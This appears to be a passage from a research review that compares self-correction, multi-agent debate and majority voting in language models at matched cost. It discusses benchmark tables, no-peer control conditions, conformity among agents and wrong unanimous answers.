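Zhang tested five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, keeping the first answers fixed to isolate the effect of wording. All five prompts lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check did the least damage, while forceful instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. However, the least harmful wording depends on the task. Huang and colleagues tested three review prompts on Meta's Llama-2. Asking it to verify its answer and explain did the least harm on GSM8K after one round (accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.0%) and the most on CommonSenseQA (from 64.0% to 24.0%).

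Outside feedback has a much larger effect, provided the model can use it. *Meeseeks* (2025), which tests how well models follow detailed instructions, gave models feedback after each attempt, and most improved by more than 50 percentage points between the first and third. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool to check whether the web links they cited worked. After correction, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 7.5% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, which kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

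Repeated sampling needs a different control, a vote that uses the same number of model calls. Replacing an answer with a new, independent one doesn't change expected accuracy, so random variation alone doesn't explain a consistent gain such as the one in *Think Twice*. But a vote might improve accuracy more, and Tian and colleagues don't report that comparison. With an earlier version of GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues found that a vote over three answers raised GSM8K accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%, while self-correction with three calls didn't raise it.

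A model with the right training can do better by combining self-correction with voting. Kumar and colleagues found that a plain vote over 32 answers per problem added 7.4 points for their trained model, while drawing 16 answers, correcting each once and then voting added 10.5. The second setup is close to a no-peer condition, and it shows that revision followed by a vote can beat extra samples without any exchange between agents. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026) reports that a more elaborate method, which carries forward short notes on what worked and what to avoid, beat votes over 64 answers on the 2025 AIME. The votes already scored 96.7% and 93.3% for the two models tested, and the competition has only 30 problems, so the method could solve at most one or two more.

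### When a second look helps or harms

Two of Zhang's results show how much the effect of self-correction depends on starting accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5.4% for the 70B model, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 points while the 70B model's fell 1.1. The 8B model started at 17.4% accuracy, so it had few right answers to lose. The 70B model started at 89.3%, above its break-even point of about 87%.

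The smaller model's gain probably has more to do with its first answers than with its ability to reconsider. Many ordinary models in this trial had implausibly low first scores on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 40.9%, far below the 75.9% that GPT-3.5 had reached in 2023. At least one model's replies were limited to 256 tokens, which can cut off a solution before the answer.

Self-correction is most promising when many first answers are wrong and the model can check them reliably, either because the task makes checking easy or because the model has been trained to do it. It is risky when most first answers are right, when wrong alternatives look plausible, or when the prompt pushes the model to change its answer. It is similarly risky on tasks without a definite right answer. Stav and colleagues reported that in the word game Codenames, where one player gives clues to another, Claude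 Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues on review, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Revising only selected answers can limit the damage. Zhang trained a small program to predict from the first reply whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, selective revision left Qwen3-Coder-30B at its original 56.1%, while revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%. Training the program also requires questions with known answers, and Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't confirm that the training and test questions were always separate.

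## Comparisons of debate and voting at equal cost

Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote over three answers, although the debate generated more. Huang and colleagues reran the GSM8K experiment with votes over as many answers as the debate generated. They kept the original prompts and the three agents, and ran GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test questions instead of 100.

| Answers generated | Vote (%) | Debate (%) |
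|---|---|---|
| 1 (single answer) | 76.7 | – |
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

One round of debate scored 0.7 points above a three-answer vote. A second round added nothing, while voting kept improving with more answers. With nine answers each, voting scored 5.2 points higher, a difference of about 69 questions, which is far more than chance would explain. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is another way of finding consistency among several answers, in which the models, rather than a vote count, select the final one.

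Comparing debate with a budget-matched vote can't separate the effect of what agents read in their peers' messages from the effect of revising their answers. If both methods score 84%, the messages could have either raised or lowered accuracy. They raised it by four points if the same agents would have scored 80% by revising alone and then voting, and lowered it by two if those agents would have scored 86%.

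### Tests on more models and tasks

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* has the widest comparison of debate and voting with equal numbers of answers. It covers 23 open models from 11 developers, the largest with 109 billion parameters. The table compares debates among three copies of a model with votes over nine answers, using runs corrected for context-window overflow.

| Task | Single answer (%) | Debate (%) | Vote over nine (%) |
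|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on every task except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. The vote produced nearly the same gains with less than a third of the tokens. The difference between debate and the vote was statistically significant only on CommonSenseQA, where the vote scored 2.3 points higher. All the models answered the same 100 questions per task, so these averages may not hold for other questions.

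Debate also stopped helping early in a separate trial with ten teams of different models. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange of answers, then stayed flat through round five. Later rounds still use model calls that could instead generate new answers for a vote.

Choi and colleagues had teams of five copies of a model debate, and compared the results with a vote over the five first answers. Debate had the advantage of more computation, since two rounds of revision brought its total to 15 answers. The table shows results after two rounds for the format in which every agent reads every other agent's reply. The HellaSwag task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and the HH-RLHF task is to identify which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

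| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: vote (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: debate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: vote (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| MMLU, medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonSenseQA | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
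| Mean | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

With Qwen, debate trails the vote overall only because of arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five tests, debate averages 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. Some of debate's leads on individual tests are uncertain. On formal logic, it leads by about two questions, and another table in the same paper lists that debate result as 52.4%, which would put it behind the vote. With Llama, the vote leads even without arithmetic and GSM8K, averaging 66.1% to debate's 64.7%.

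Debate did surprisingly badly with Qwen on arithmetic. A single agent averaged 81.4% accuracy and voting reached 99.0%, so the wrong answers must rarely have matched. Debate scored below the single agent, and a third round lowered its accuracy to 67.0%. Perhaps agents dropped right answers after reading bad arguments, but a scoring program that misread debate replies would produce the same pattern. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate and voting performed about equally well on arithmetic.

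Choi and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two tasks. Voting and two-round debate scored almost the same, with voting at 94.3% and debate at 94.0% on GSM8K, and 86.7% and 86.3% on HellaSwag. However, a single answer from this model scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1% for the 7B model. Unreadable or unfinished replies are a likelier cause than weaker reasoning, and a vote or a second attempt can make up for many of them.

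### The effect of prompts and settings

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on 36 combinations of model and benchmark, using nine benchmarks and four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1). No method significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than a fifth of the combinations, and the adversarial method of Liang and colleagues never significantly beat the single answer. With GPT-4o-mini, that method scored 51.9% on competition maths, compared with 72.9% for the single answer.

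Zhang and colleagues compared debate with voting on every test where a program could count the answers. With GPT-4o-mini, voting beat the plain debate format of Du and colleagues on six of the seven tests, averaging 80.4% to debate's 77.7%. The exception was competition maths, where debate scored 75.4% and voting 74.0%. When they increased the number of tokens, voting improved steadily, while the debate methods either didn't improve reliably or stayed behind voting.

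Part of debate's deficit comes from the prompts. The voting models were prompted with "Let's think step by step", but the debaters in the plain format were not. On MMLU, that instruction alone raised the accuracy of a single answer from 65.3% to 80.7%. Debate without it reached 74.7%, well above the 65.3% baseline but below a single answer with the instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that adding step-by-step reasoning helped debate too. But the prompts don't explain the whole deficit, because Exchange-of-Thought, a debate method that already includes step-by-step reasoning, scored only 67.9% on MMLU.

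The only large gain in these tests came from AgentVerse, a method that uses outside feedback. It solved 85.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 78.1% for a single step-by-step answer. AgentVerse runs the code and shows agents the results, which gives them information that neither voting nor ordinary debate provides.

Better tuning might also help debate. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit and colleagues (2024) found that debate didn't reliably beat other ways of combining several answers, and that its results depended heavily on its settings. Zhang and colleagues object that those tests focused on medical questions. In their own tests, raising the number of agents from three to nine and the number of rounds from two to four rarely changed the outcome. The exception was Exchange-of-Thought on GSM8K, which overtook the single answer as the number of agents grew.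 But they didn't vary how readily agents agree, a setting that affected accuracy in Du and colleagues' experiments. Their results therefore rule out a simple shortage of agents or rounds as the problem, but leave open whether better instructions would help.

### Hard questions and weaker models

Voting works badly when the right answer is rare, because it picks the most common answer. Debate might do better there if agents can recognize a good solution. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, with up to 16 answers per problem for each method. They used MATH-500, a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty, and 60 much harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. A debate stopped early if all its agents agreed.

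| Model | MATH-500: vote (%) | MATH-500: 8 agents, 2 rounds (%) | MATH-500: 2 agents, 8 rounds (%) | AIME: vote (%) | AIME: 8 agents, 2 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.1 | 51.5 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1 | 72.0 | 69.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 80.2 | 76.0 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1 | 82.3 | 78.3 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
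| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 79.2 | 77.2 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that debate becomes relatively more useful as problems get harder and models get weaker. Their AIME results fit that conclusion, but the differences are tiny. Debate doubled the 1.5B model's score from 1.3 problems solved to 2.7, averaged over three runs. With GPT-4o, voting solved two more problems than debate in a single run. They also write that debate doubled the 3B model's score, but the best debate format reached 11.1%, compared with 8.9% for voting.

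The MATH-500 columns support a firmer conclusion. For every model in the table, debate did better with many agents and few rounds than with few agents and many rounds. Debate with eight agents and two rounds is similar to an ordinary vote, and its scores are close to those of a vote. Early stopping may explain some of the gap between few and many agents, because two agents can agree sooner than eight and then use fewer of the 16 answers they are allowed.

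A single 3B model revising its own answers did even worse, scoring 59.4% on MATH-500 after 16 rounds, about ten points below two agents debating for eight rounds. This suggests that peers' solutions help a weak model, but the solo condition also had fewer agents and no vote, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing those solutions. There is more direct evidence from problems that only one of four 3B agents got right at first, 64% of which the team answered correctly after four rounds of debate. An immediate vote would have picked the wrong answer whenever at least two of the other agents agreed on one, and would have tied otherwise.

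*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared voting and debate with the same limit of 960 generated tokens per question. It tested two 8B models on GSM8K and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Voting used three answers of up to 320 tokens each. In the debate, two agents exchanged short arguments for three rounds, and then a moderator decided.

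| Test and model | Single answer (%) | Vote over three (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral-3-8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral-3-8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate came first in one of four cases, on MuSiQue, where it had the advantage of using more tokens. Voters there typically used 26 to 117 of their 960 tokens, and debates used 422 to 518. On GSM8K, the 192-token limit on opening arguments probably hurt debate, because it is tight for a worked solution. Ministral's poor voting result on GSM8K is also questionable, since some of its replies contained garbled arithmetic or no readable answer.

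Hu and colleagues then asked whether the votes could predict when debate would help. For Llama on MuSiQue, debate's advantage came from the 74 questions on which all three voters gave different answers. Debate answered 35% of these correctly, compared with 16% for voting. On the other 226 questions, debate did slightly worse than voting. The pattern was the same but weaker for Ministral. When all three answers differ, there is no majority, so drawing a few more answers might have helped as much as debating, but Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

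Using debate only on those questions raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but these gains could be due to chance. This approach also missed many of the questions that debate got right and the vote got wrong. Hu and colleagues state that 66% of these had unanimous wrong votes, but their counts for Llama imply 17 of 47, or 36%. The 66% figure matches the total that also includes two-to-one votes. Even at 36%, any rule that waits for disagreement before starting a debate would miss more than a third of these questions.

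Choosing the best of the three methods for each question, using the correct answers, would have raised accuracy on MuSiQue by about 14 points for both models. This figure overstates how well the methods complement each other. Each method sampled its answers separately, so running any one of them three times and keeping the best answer would also have raised accuracy.

### How debate can beat a vote

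A debate can outperform a vote on its own first answers in two ways. It can rescue a right answer that was in the minority, or it can produce one that no agent had at the start. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, turn this into an identity. Let w be the share of questions the first vote gets right, h the share on which at least one agent is right but the vote is wrong, and m the share on which no agent is right. If debate loses a fraction L of the first group, recovers R of the second and solves I of the third, then:

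gain over the vote = hR + mI − wL

Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right. On 15 of the others, some agents give the right answer but are outvoted, and on the remaining 15 no agent gives it. If debate recovers six of the outvoted answers and finds one new answer, but loses five that the vote had right, the score rises from 70 to 72. If all the agents make the same mistakes, the right answer is rarely outvoted, so debate has little to recover.

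Zhao and colleagues report one of the better results for debate among copies of a single model. They had four copies of Qwen3-4B debate for five rounds, and compared the third round with a vote over 20 answers. Across eight sets of questions, debate averaged 74.8% and the vote averaged 71.6%.

Most of that lead comes from one set of 60 questions about moral judgments, on which debate scored 50.0% and the vote 30.0%. On the other seven sets, debate averaged 78.3% and the vote 77.5%. Debate's largest lead there was on graduate-level science questions, 52.3% to 49.1%, and the vote was ahead on MATH-500 and computer science. Debate may have overcome a shared error on the moral questions, where the vote did badly, since adding more votes only makes a shared error more certain to win. But a 20-point gain on 60 questions is too little evidence to establish a general advantage.

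The benefit of debate also depends on the model. In the same paper, the older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing over the vote as debate went on, while Qwen3-4B stayed ahead of the vote across rounds. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' suggestion that weaker models benefit most. Both could be right if a model must be able to recognize a good argument to benefit from debate, but benefits less once it can solve most problems on its own.

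### When reading and reasoning share a token limit

Comparisons that match the number of answers leave out the cost of reading. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, count it by giving each agent a fixed window for everything it reads and writes. If the window holds W tokens, the question takes q, each peer message takes m, and formatting takes c, an agent in a team of n has this many tokens left for its own reasoning:

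g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

If a context window holds 2,000 tokens, the question takes 150, each message from another agent takes 300 and formatting takes 50, an agent in a team of three has 1,200 tokens left for its own reasoning. In a team of six it has 300, which may not be enough to finish a solution. A voter has 1,800 regardless of team size because it reads no messages. Adding debaters therefore adds votes but leaves less space for the reasoning behind each one. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with one such window, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the best team has about five agents and that a team of eight runs out of space in the window.

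The comparison covered 980 settings across five open models and four reasoning tasks, with the same window and number of agents for debate and voting. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings. Debate was significantly better in 0.5%, or about five. If the two methods were equally good, a conventional significance test would usually produce more debate wins than that by chance. However, the settings share models and questions, so their results are far from independent.

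Voting's lead was largest with tight windows and almost vanished with loose ones. Current models can read far more than a short debate about a maths problem contains, so a tight window reflects a limit on spending more than a limit of the technology. The ranking can also depend on which cost is held equal. Nguyen and colleagues cite Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), who found the opposite ranking when each agent had its own context instead of a shared budget. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, describes that work as favoring debate or other ways of combining answers at some budgets and self-consistency at others.

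### Newer and stronger models

GSM8K is now too easy to test whether debate helps strong models. Nilayam and colleagues ran the original debate procedure on 100 of its questions with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Over two rounds of revision, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.7%, while GPT-4.1-mini started and finished at 93.3%. Nilayam and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to saturation, meaning that the models made too few errors for debate to correct. They also ran debates with four rounds of revision on harder tests.

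| Model and test | First answers (%) | After debate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 36.7 | 45.2 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, graduate-level science | 68.6 | 74.1 | +5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard competition maths | 79.4 | 81.3 | +1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, hard competition maths | 80.2 | 80.6 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1, graduate-level science | 66.4 | 66.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1, hard competition maths | 75.9 | 74.9 | −1.0 |
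| GPT-4.1-nano, hard competition maths | 67.4 | 66.2 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 42.0 | 33.0 | −9.0 |

Difficulty alone doesn't predict these results. GPT-4.1 gained on its hardest test, but the 1B Llama model lost nine points on a test where it also had many errors to correct. Gemini gained on science questions and GPT-4.1 didn't, though their starting scores were only two points apart.

To explain such differences, Nilayam and colleagues split an agent's response into detection and generation. Detection is whether the agent changes the answer it was given, and generation is whether the new answer is right. The detection rate in debate ranged from 1.3% for Gemini on hard maths to 21.0% for GPT-4.1 on the AIME. The new answer was wrong more than half the time in every group they analyzed. The term "detection" overstates what is measured, because an agent can change an answer by chance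 or to follow its peers, without noticing an error.

On the AIME, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose by 8.5 points, so most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another. For Llama-3.2-1B, 94% of the changed answers were wrong, and it corrected too few wrong answers to make up for the right ones it abandoned.

Nilayam and colleagues ran no vote as a control, so these gains can't be credited to debate rather than voting. They suggest that the jump after the first exchange, 6.7 of the 8.5 points on the AIME, reflects a majority-vote effect. The scores must be averages over individual agents, since a single vote on each of 100 questions can't produce 91.33%, but such averages can still rise when agents adopt a correct answer that most of their peers already have. In that case, a vote on the first answers would have been right without any debate.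 The team also set the sampling temperature, which controls how random replies are, to zero or the lowest value available. Copies of a model then start with very similar answers, which leaves less for either debate or voting to improve. Gemini also ran with its extended reasoning turned off, so its results are weak evidence of how it would debate with reasoning on.

### Open-ended work

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* provides little evidence that debate is most useful for tasks where a program can't count answers to take a vote. AI judges checked the claims in biographies of 40 computer scientists against reference articles. Of the claims they could verify, 54.6% were correct for a single agent, 55.6% after debate and 64.6% for the independent-sampling control. The control's figure is odd, because a majority vote can't combine biographies, and nine independent ones should on average be about as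 accurate as one. The comparison with a single agent is easier to interpret, and debate's gain of 1 percentage point is much smaller than the 7.8 points that Du and colleagues found in 2023.

Debate also did little to improve summaries of news articles. Choi and colleagues scored the best agent in each round by how many words its summary shared with a reference summary. The score rose from 27.6 for the best agent working alone to 28.3 after three rounds of debate. A measure based on longer matching sequences fell from 18.7 to 18.5.

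On questions of opinion, debate may affect what agents write but not which answers they choose. Qian had teams of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions with fixed answer options. The models included three versions of GPT-5.6. Members reported strong agreement with a peer in 71–96% of replies when told to be friendly and 10–19% when told to be hostile. Yet for every kind of team, a member's last choice matched its first in more than 92% of comparisons, so a vote after the debate would rarely differ from a vote before it. These questions have no right answers, so the results can't show whether the models failed to change answers they should have changed or had no good reason to change them.

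In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) built two multi-agent debate tools to give feedback on research papers. They registered their plan in advance and expected the tools to win. For 44 meta-analyses in economics, researchers ranked three AI reports on their own paper by usefulness, without knowing which system had written each one. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model and the other two from the debate tools. All three had the same length and template.

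The authors preferred the single pass, ranking it on average 0.66 places above one debate tool (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above the other (0.16 to 0.95). The second tool used about 30 times as many tokens as the single pass, so extra computation can't explain the preference. The result covers only two tools in one field, and it measures how useful the feedback seemed for finished papers.

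An AI judge would have given a different result. Gemini, the only judge whose model family had written none of the reports, ranked the more expensive debate tool first. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the journal's real referee report last, while authors who remembered their real report usually ranked it first. A debate method can therefore rank above a single answer when a model grades them, even if the people it is meant to help prefer the single answer.

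## Experiments that compare debate with a matched no-peer condition

Three papers from 2026 compare debate in detail with a no-peer condition, in which agents revise their answers alone, as many times as debaters do, and then vote. With copies of GPT-4o, the team's vote was no more accurate after debate than after revising alone. With copies of three small open models, the debaters' vote scored lower in all six tests, though some of the gaps could be due to chance. In the third paper, debate was about as accurate as revising alone or better, but more of the debating teams agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. In a fourth paper, which includes reasoning models, debate ended with more correct answers than revising alone.

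### GPT-4o on disputed exam questions

Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of those have no second-round records, which leaves 1,040 disputed questions and 5,200 answers to revise. Each copy revised its answer once under each of the three conditions in the table. Questions on which all five copies agreed kept their first answer.

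| Condition | Answers changed (%) | Individual accuracy, disputed questions (%) | Vote accuracy, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.88 | 76.22 |
| No peers | 36.98 | 42.17 | 77.35 |
| Peers' answers | 46.85 | 44.48 | 77.18 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56 | 45.87 | 77.35 |

Without any peer information, 1,923 of the 5,200 answers (37%) changed. Of these, 727 went from wrong to right, 452 from right to wrong, and 744 from one wrong answer to another. The net gain was 275 right answers, or 5.3 percentage points. Individual accuracy rose by 9.0 points with debate, but 5.3 of those points come from re-evaluation and only 3.7 from the peers, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the peers' effect.

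The 3.7-point difference disappeared after the majority vote. Revision in the no-peer condition corrected 130 wrong majority answers but made 75 right ones wrong, a net gain of 55 questions, or 1.1 points. Debate with reasoning and the no-peer condition each got 107 questions right that the other got wrong. These 214 questions were about a fifth of the disputed ones. Debate used 57% more tokens.

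The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points over all questions. The two conditions could differ only on questions where the agents disagreed, and on those alone the interval is about ±2.8 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from peers on the disputed questions, but not a modest one.

Among agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it when they revised alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% had a majority of peers with it. Agents showed some ability to recognize the right answer when a peer had it. Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers backed an agent's own first answer and found that agents that read peers' reasoning moved from wrong to right in 40.4% of cases and from right to wrong in 32.1%.

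A smaller test with graduate-level science questions also suggests that individual agents benefit. On 60 disputed questions, agents that read their peers' reasoning were 3 to 13 points more accurate than agents that revised alone, at every team size from three to 11. These scores are for individual agents, and the main experiment shows that such gains can easily fail to make the vote more accurate.

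### Whether a switch to a peer's answer shows conformity

Agents kept 3,277 answers in the no-peer condition, but switched 960 of them (29.3%) to a peer's answer when they could see the others' choices. Hao and colleagues call this "strict conformity", but some of these switches may be due to chance, because an agent that kept its answer in one no-peer call might have changed it in another.

The published counts allow a rough correction:

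| | Kept after seeing peers' answers | Changed after seeing peers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept without peers | 2,183 | 1,094 |
| Changed without peers | 581 | 1,342 |

If peers' answers had no effect, the two calls would sample from the same distribution, and the counts of 1,094 and 581 would be about equal. The difference of 513 is a better estimate of the net effect of peers, and it is little more than half of the 960 cases labeled as strict conformity. The effect is net because peers can also stop an agent from changing its answer, for example by agreeing with it.

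Seeing peers' answers prevented more changes than it caused in Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus, which changed 74.1% of its answers to disputed questions when it revised alone but 47.8% after it saw its peers' answers. Qwen3-Plus still had 169 cases of conformity under the strict definition. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 11.9% of its answers without peers, and its copies disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions. Hao and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the team votes for these two models.

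An agent can also abandon a right answer during debate without copying a peer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes debates about facts among three copies of a model. Of 648 agents that were right in the first round, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given in that round, and only two adopted a peer's answer. The paper does not explain why. Using the number of right answers lost during debate to measure peer pressure would have included all of these switches.

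### Relevant reasoning, unrelated reasoning and no peers

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of ten agents over three rounds, with the agents answering independently in the first. Their maths test, GSM-Hard, replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger and more unusual ones. Their other test, MMLU-Hard, consists of MMLU questions on college physics, college maths, formal logic, econometrics and professional accounting. They ran debate, a no-peer condition, and their control with reasoning from unrelated problems. The first column of the table gives the accuracy of one agent answering once, and the other columns give the accuracy of the final votes.

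| Test and model | Single answer (%) | No peers (%) | Unrelated reasoning (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |

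The first row has the most data, with 1,017 problems and three runs. The three team conditions ranked in the same order in every run. The other rows use 100 questions each, and for Llama, neither gap between debate and the no-peer condition is statistically significant.

Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude from the first row that relevant reasoning has no measurable benefit over irrelevant reasoning. This is true of the vote but not clearly of individual agents. Qwen's debaters averaged 56.1% individually, compared with 55.1% for agents that read unrelated reasoning. Voting then added 2.7 points for the debaters and 8.1 for the other group. So relevant messages may have helped individual agents a little, but the debaters' errors overlapped more, so voting corrected fewer of them.

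Ministral's large drop in accuracy on GSM-Hard has a different pattern. The accuracy of the debaters' vote fell from 27.7% on the first answers to 18.3% after one exchange, and agents that had a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. Unrelated reasoning lowered the vote's accuracy by 17 points relative to the no-peer condition, while debate lowered it by 28. More than half of the harm may therefore come from having other agents' text in the prompt, whatever it is about. In 100 cases the team got a problem right without peers and wrong in debate, and in 56 of those most of the debaters had been right in the first round.

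#### Weak first answers and short messages

Qwen's rise from 25.6% to about 60% on GSM-Hard may not be due entirely to revision, because the 25.6% is the score for a single answer, without voting. A fairer baseline is a vote on the ten agents' first answers. At least one agent had the right answer in the first round on only 39.7% of problems, so that vote could not have scored higher. Revising alone must therefore have added at least 21 points.

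Most of that gain probably reflects a poor first prompt, which included the instruction "Be concise (max 4 lines)". Replies were also limited to 350 tokens on this test. When Bertalanič and Fortuna asked a single Qwen agent to work carefully and check its calculations, with room for a longer reply, it scored 43.5% on GSM-Hard. On MMLU-Hard, one careful Qwen agent scored 66.7% with 619 tokens, the same as ten agents revising over three rounds with 6,170 tokens. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much revision adds to a good first attempt. However, the longer prompt lowered Ministral's score on GSM-Hard from 24.7% to 18.7%.

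The comparison between debate and the no-peer condition is less exposed to this problem, because both start from the same kind of first answer. But a separate limit, applied only to what agents read from peers, cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens. This can remove the step that shows why an answer is right or wrong, so debate might do better with complete arguments. Unreadable answers don't explain debate's deficit on GSM-Hard, since they made up less than 1% of replies in every condition.

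#### How stable the deficit is

Qwen scored lower on MMLU-Hard with debate than in the no-peer condition, largely because of one run. Debate scored 63%, 65% and 54% in the three runs, and the no-peer condition scored 68%, 64% and 68%. At a higher sampling temperature, debate scored 61.7% and the no-peer condition 60.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. On GSM-Hard, the no-peer condition still led by 1.4 points at that temperature.

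Showing each agent messages from fewer peers didn't help. In debates with two, four or nine peers, Qwen scored between 56.7% and 59.7% on GSM-Hard and between 59.7% and 60.7% on MMLU-Hard, below the no-peer condition each time. This makes it less likely that debate failed only because nine messages overloaded the agents.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the harm to sycophancy, the tendency to defer to others, and report rates of up to 85.5% in their main experiments. Their measure can't establish this, because it counts every agent whose answer matches the most common answer among its peers, including agents that held that answer all along. In a trial with the reasoning model Qwen3-8B-think on MMLU-Hard, the measure gave 97.4%, although only 2.2% of agents changed their answer in the last round. Comparing agreement with and without peers is more informative. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard,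 an average of 90.1% of the agents in a team gave the team's most common answer in debate, compared with 81.7% without peers.

### More agreement on wrong answers

Batra and colleagues studied how this extra agreement affects a team's errors. Each team had three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, which revised their answers for three rounds with or without peers. The 2,400 questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. The researchers measured accuracy only on questions that had a reference answer and a fixed set of options, and to which every agent gave a readable answer.

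Debate raised accuracy over a vote on the first answers from 88.0% to 89.2% for Qwen, from 77.3% to 77.8% for Llama, and by 1.2 points for Gemma, though Llama's gain could be chance. The share of teams that ended up unanimous on a wrong answer rose much more. It rose from 6.6% without peers to 9.8% in debate for Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama, and by 3.6 points for Gemma.

Some increase is to be expected, because debate produces more agreement of every kind. Teams that began with a two-to-one split became unanimous two to three times as often in debate as without peers. In 73–83% of these split teams' debates that became unanimous, the majority persuaded the dissenter. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the team ended up right or wrong, so their debates mostly strengthened the initial majority, largely regardless of whether it was right.

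Unanimity on a wrong answer matters when people use disagreement as a warning, for example by sending split decisions to a human and acting on unanimous ones. It doesn't by itself make a vote less accurate, since a wrong answer also wins two to one. When the first majority was wrong, debating teams of both Qwen and Llama became unanimous on that same answer 76% of the time. Without peers, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama, so many more of these errors would still have been visible as disagreement.

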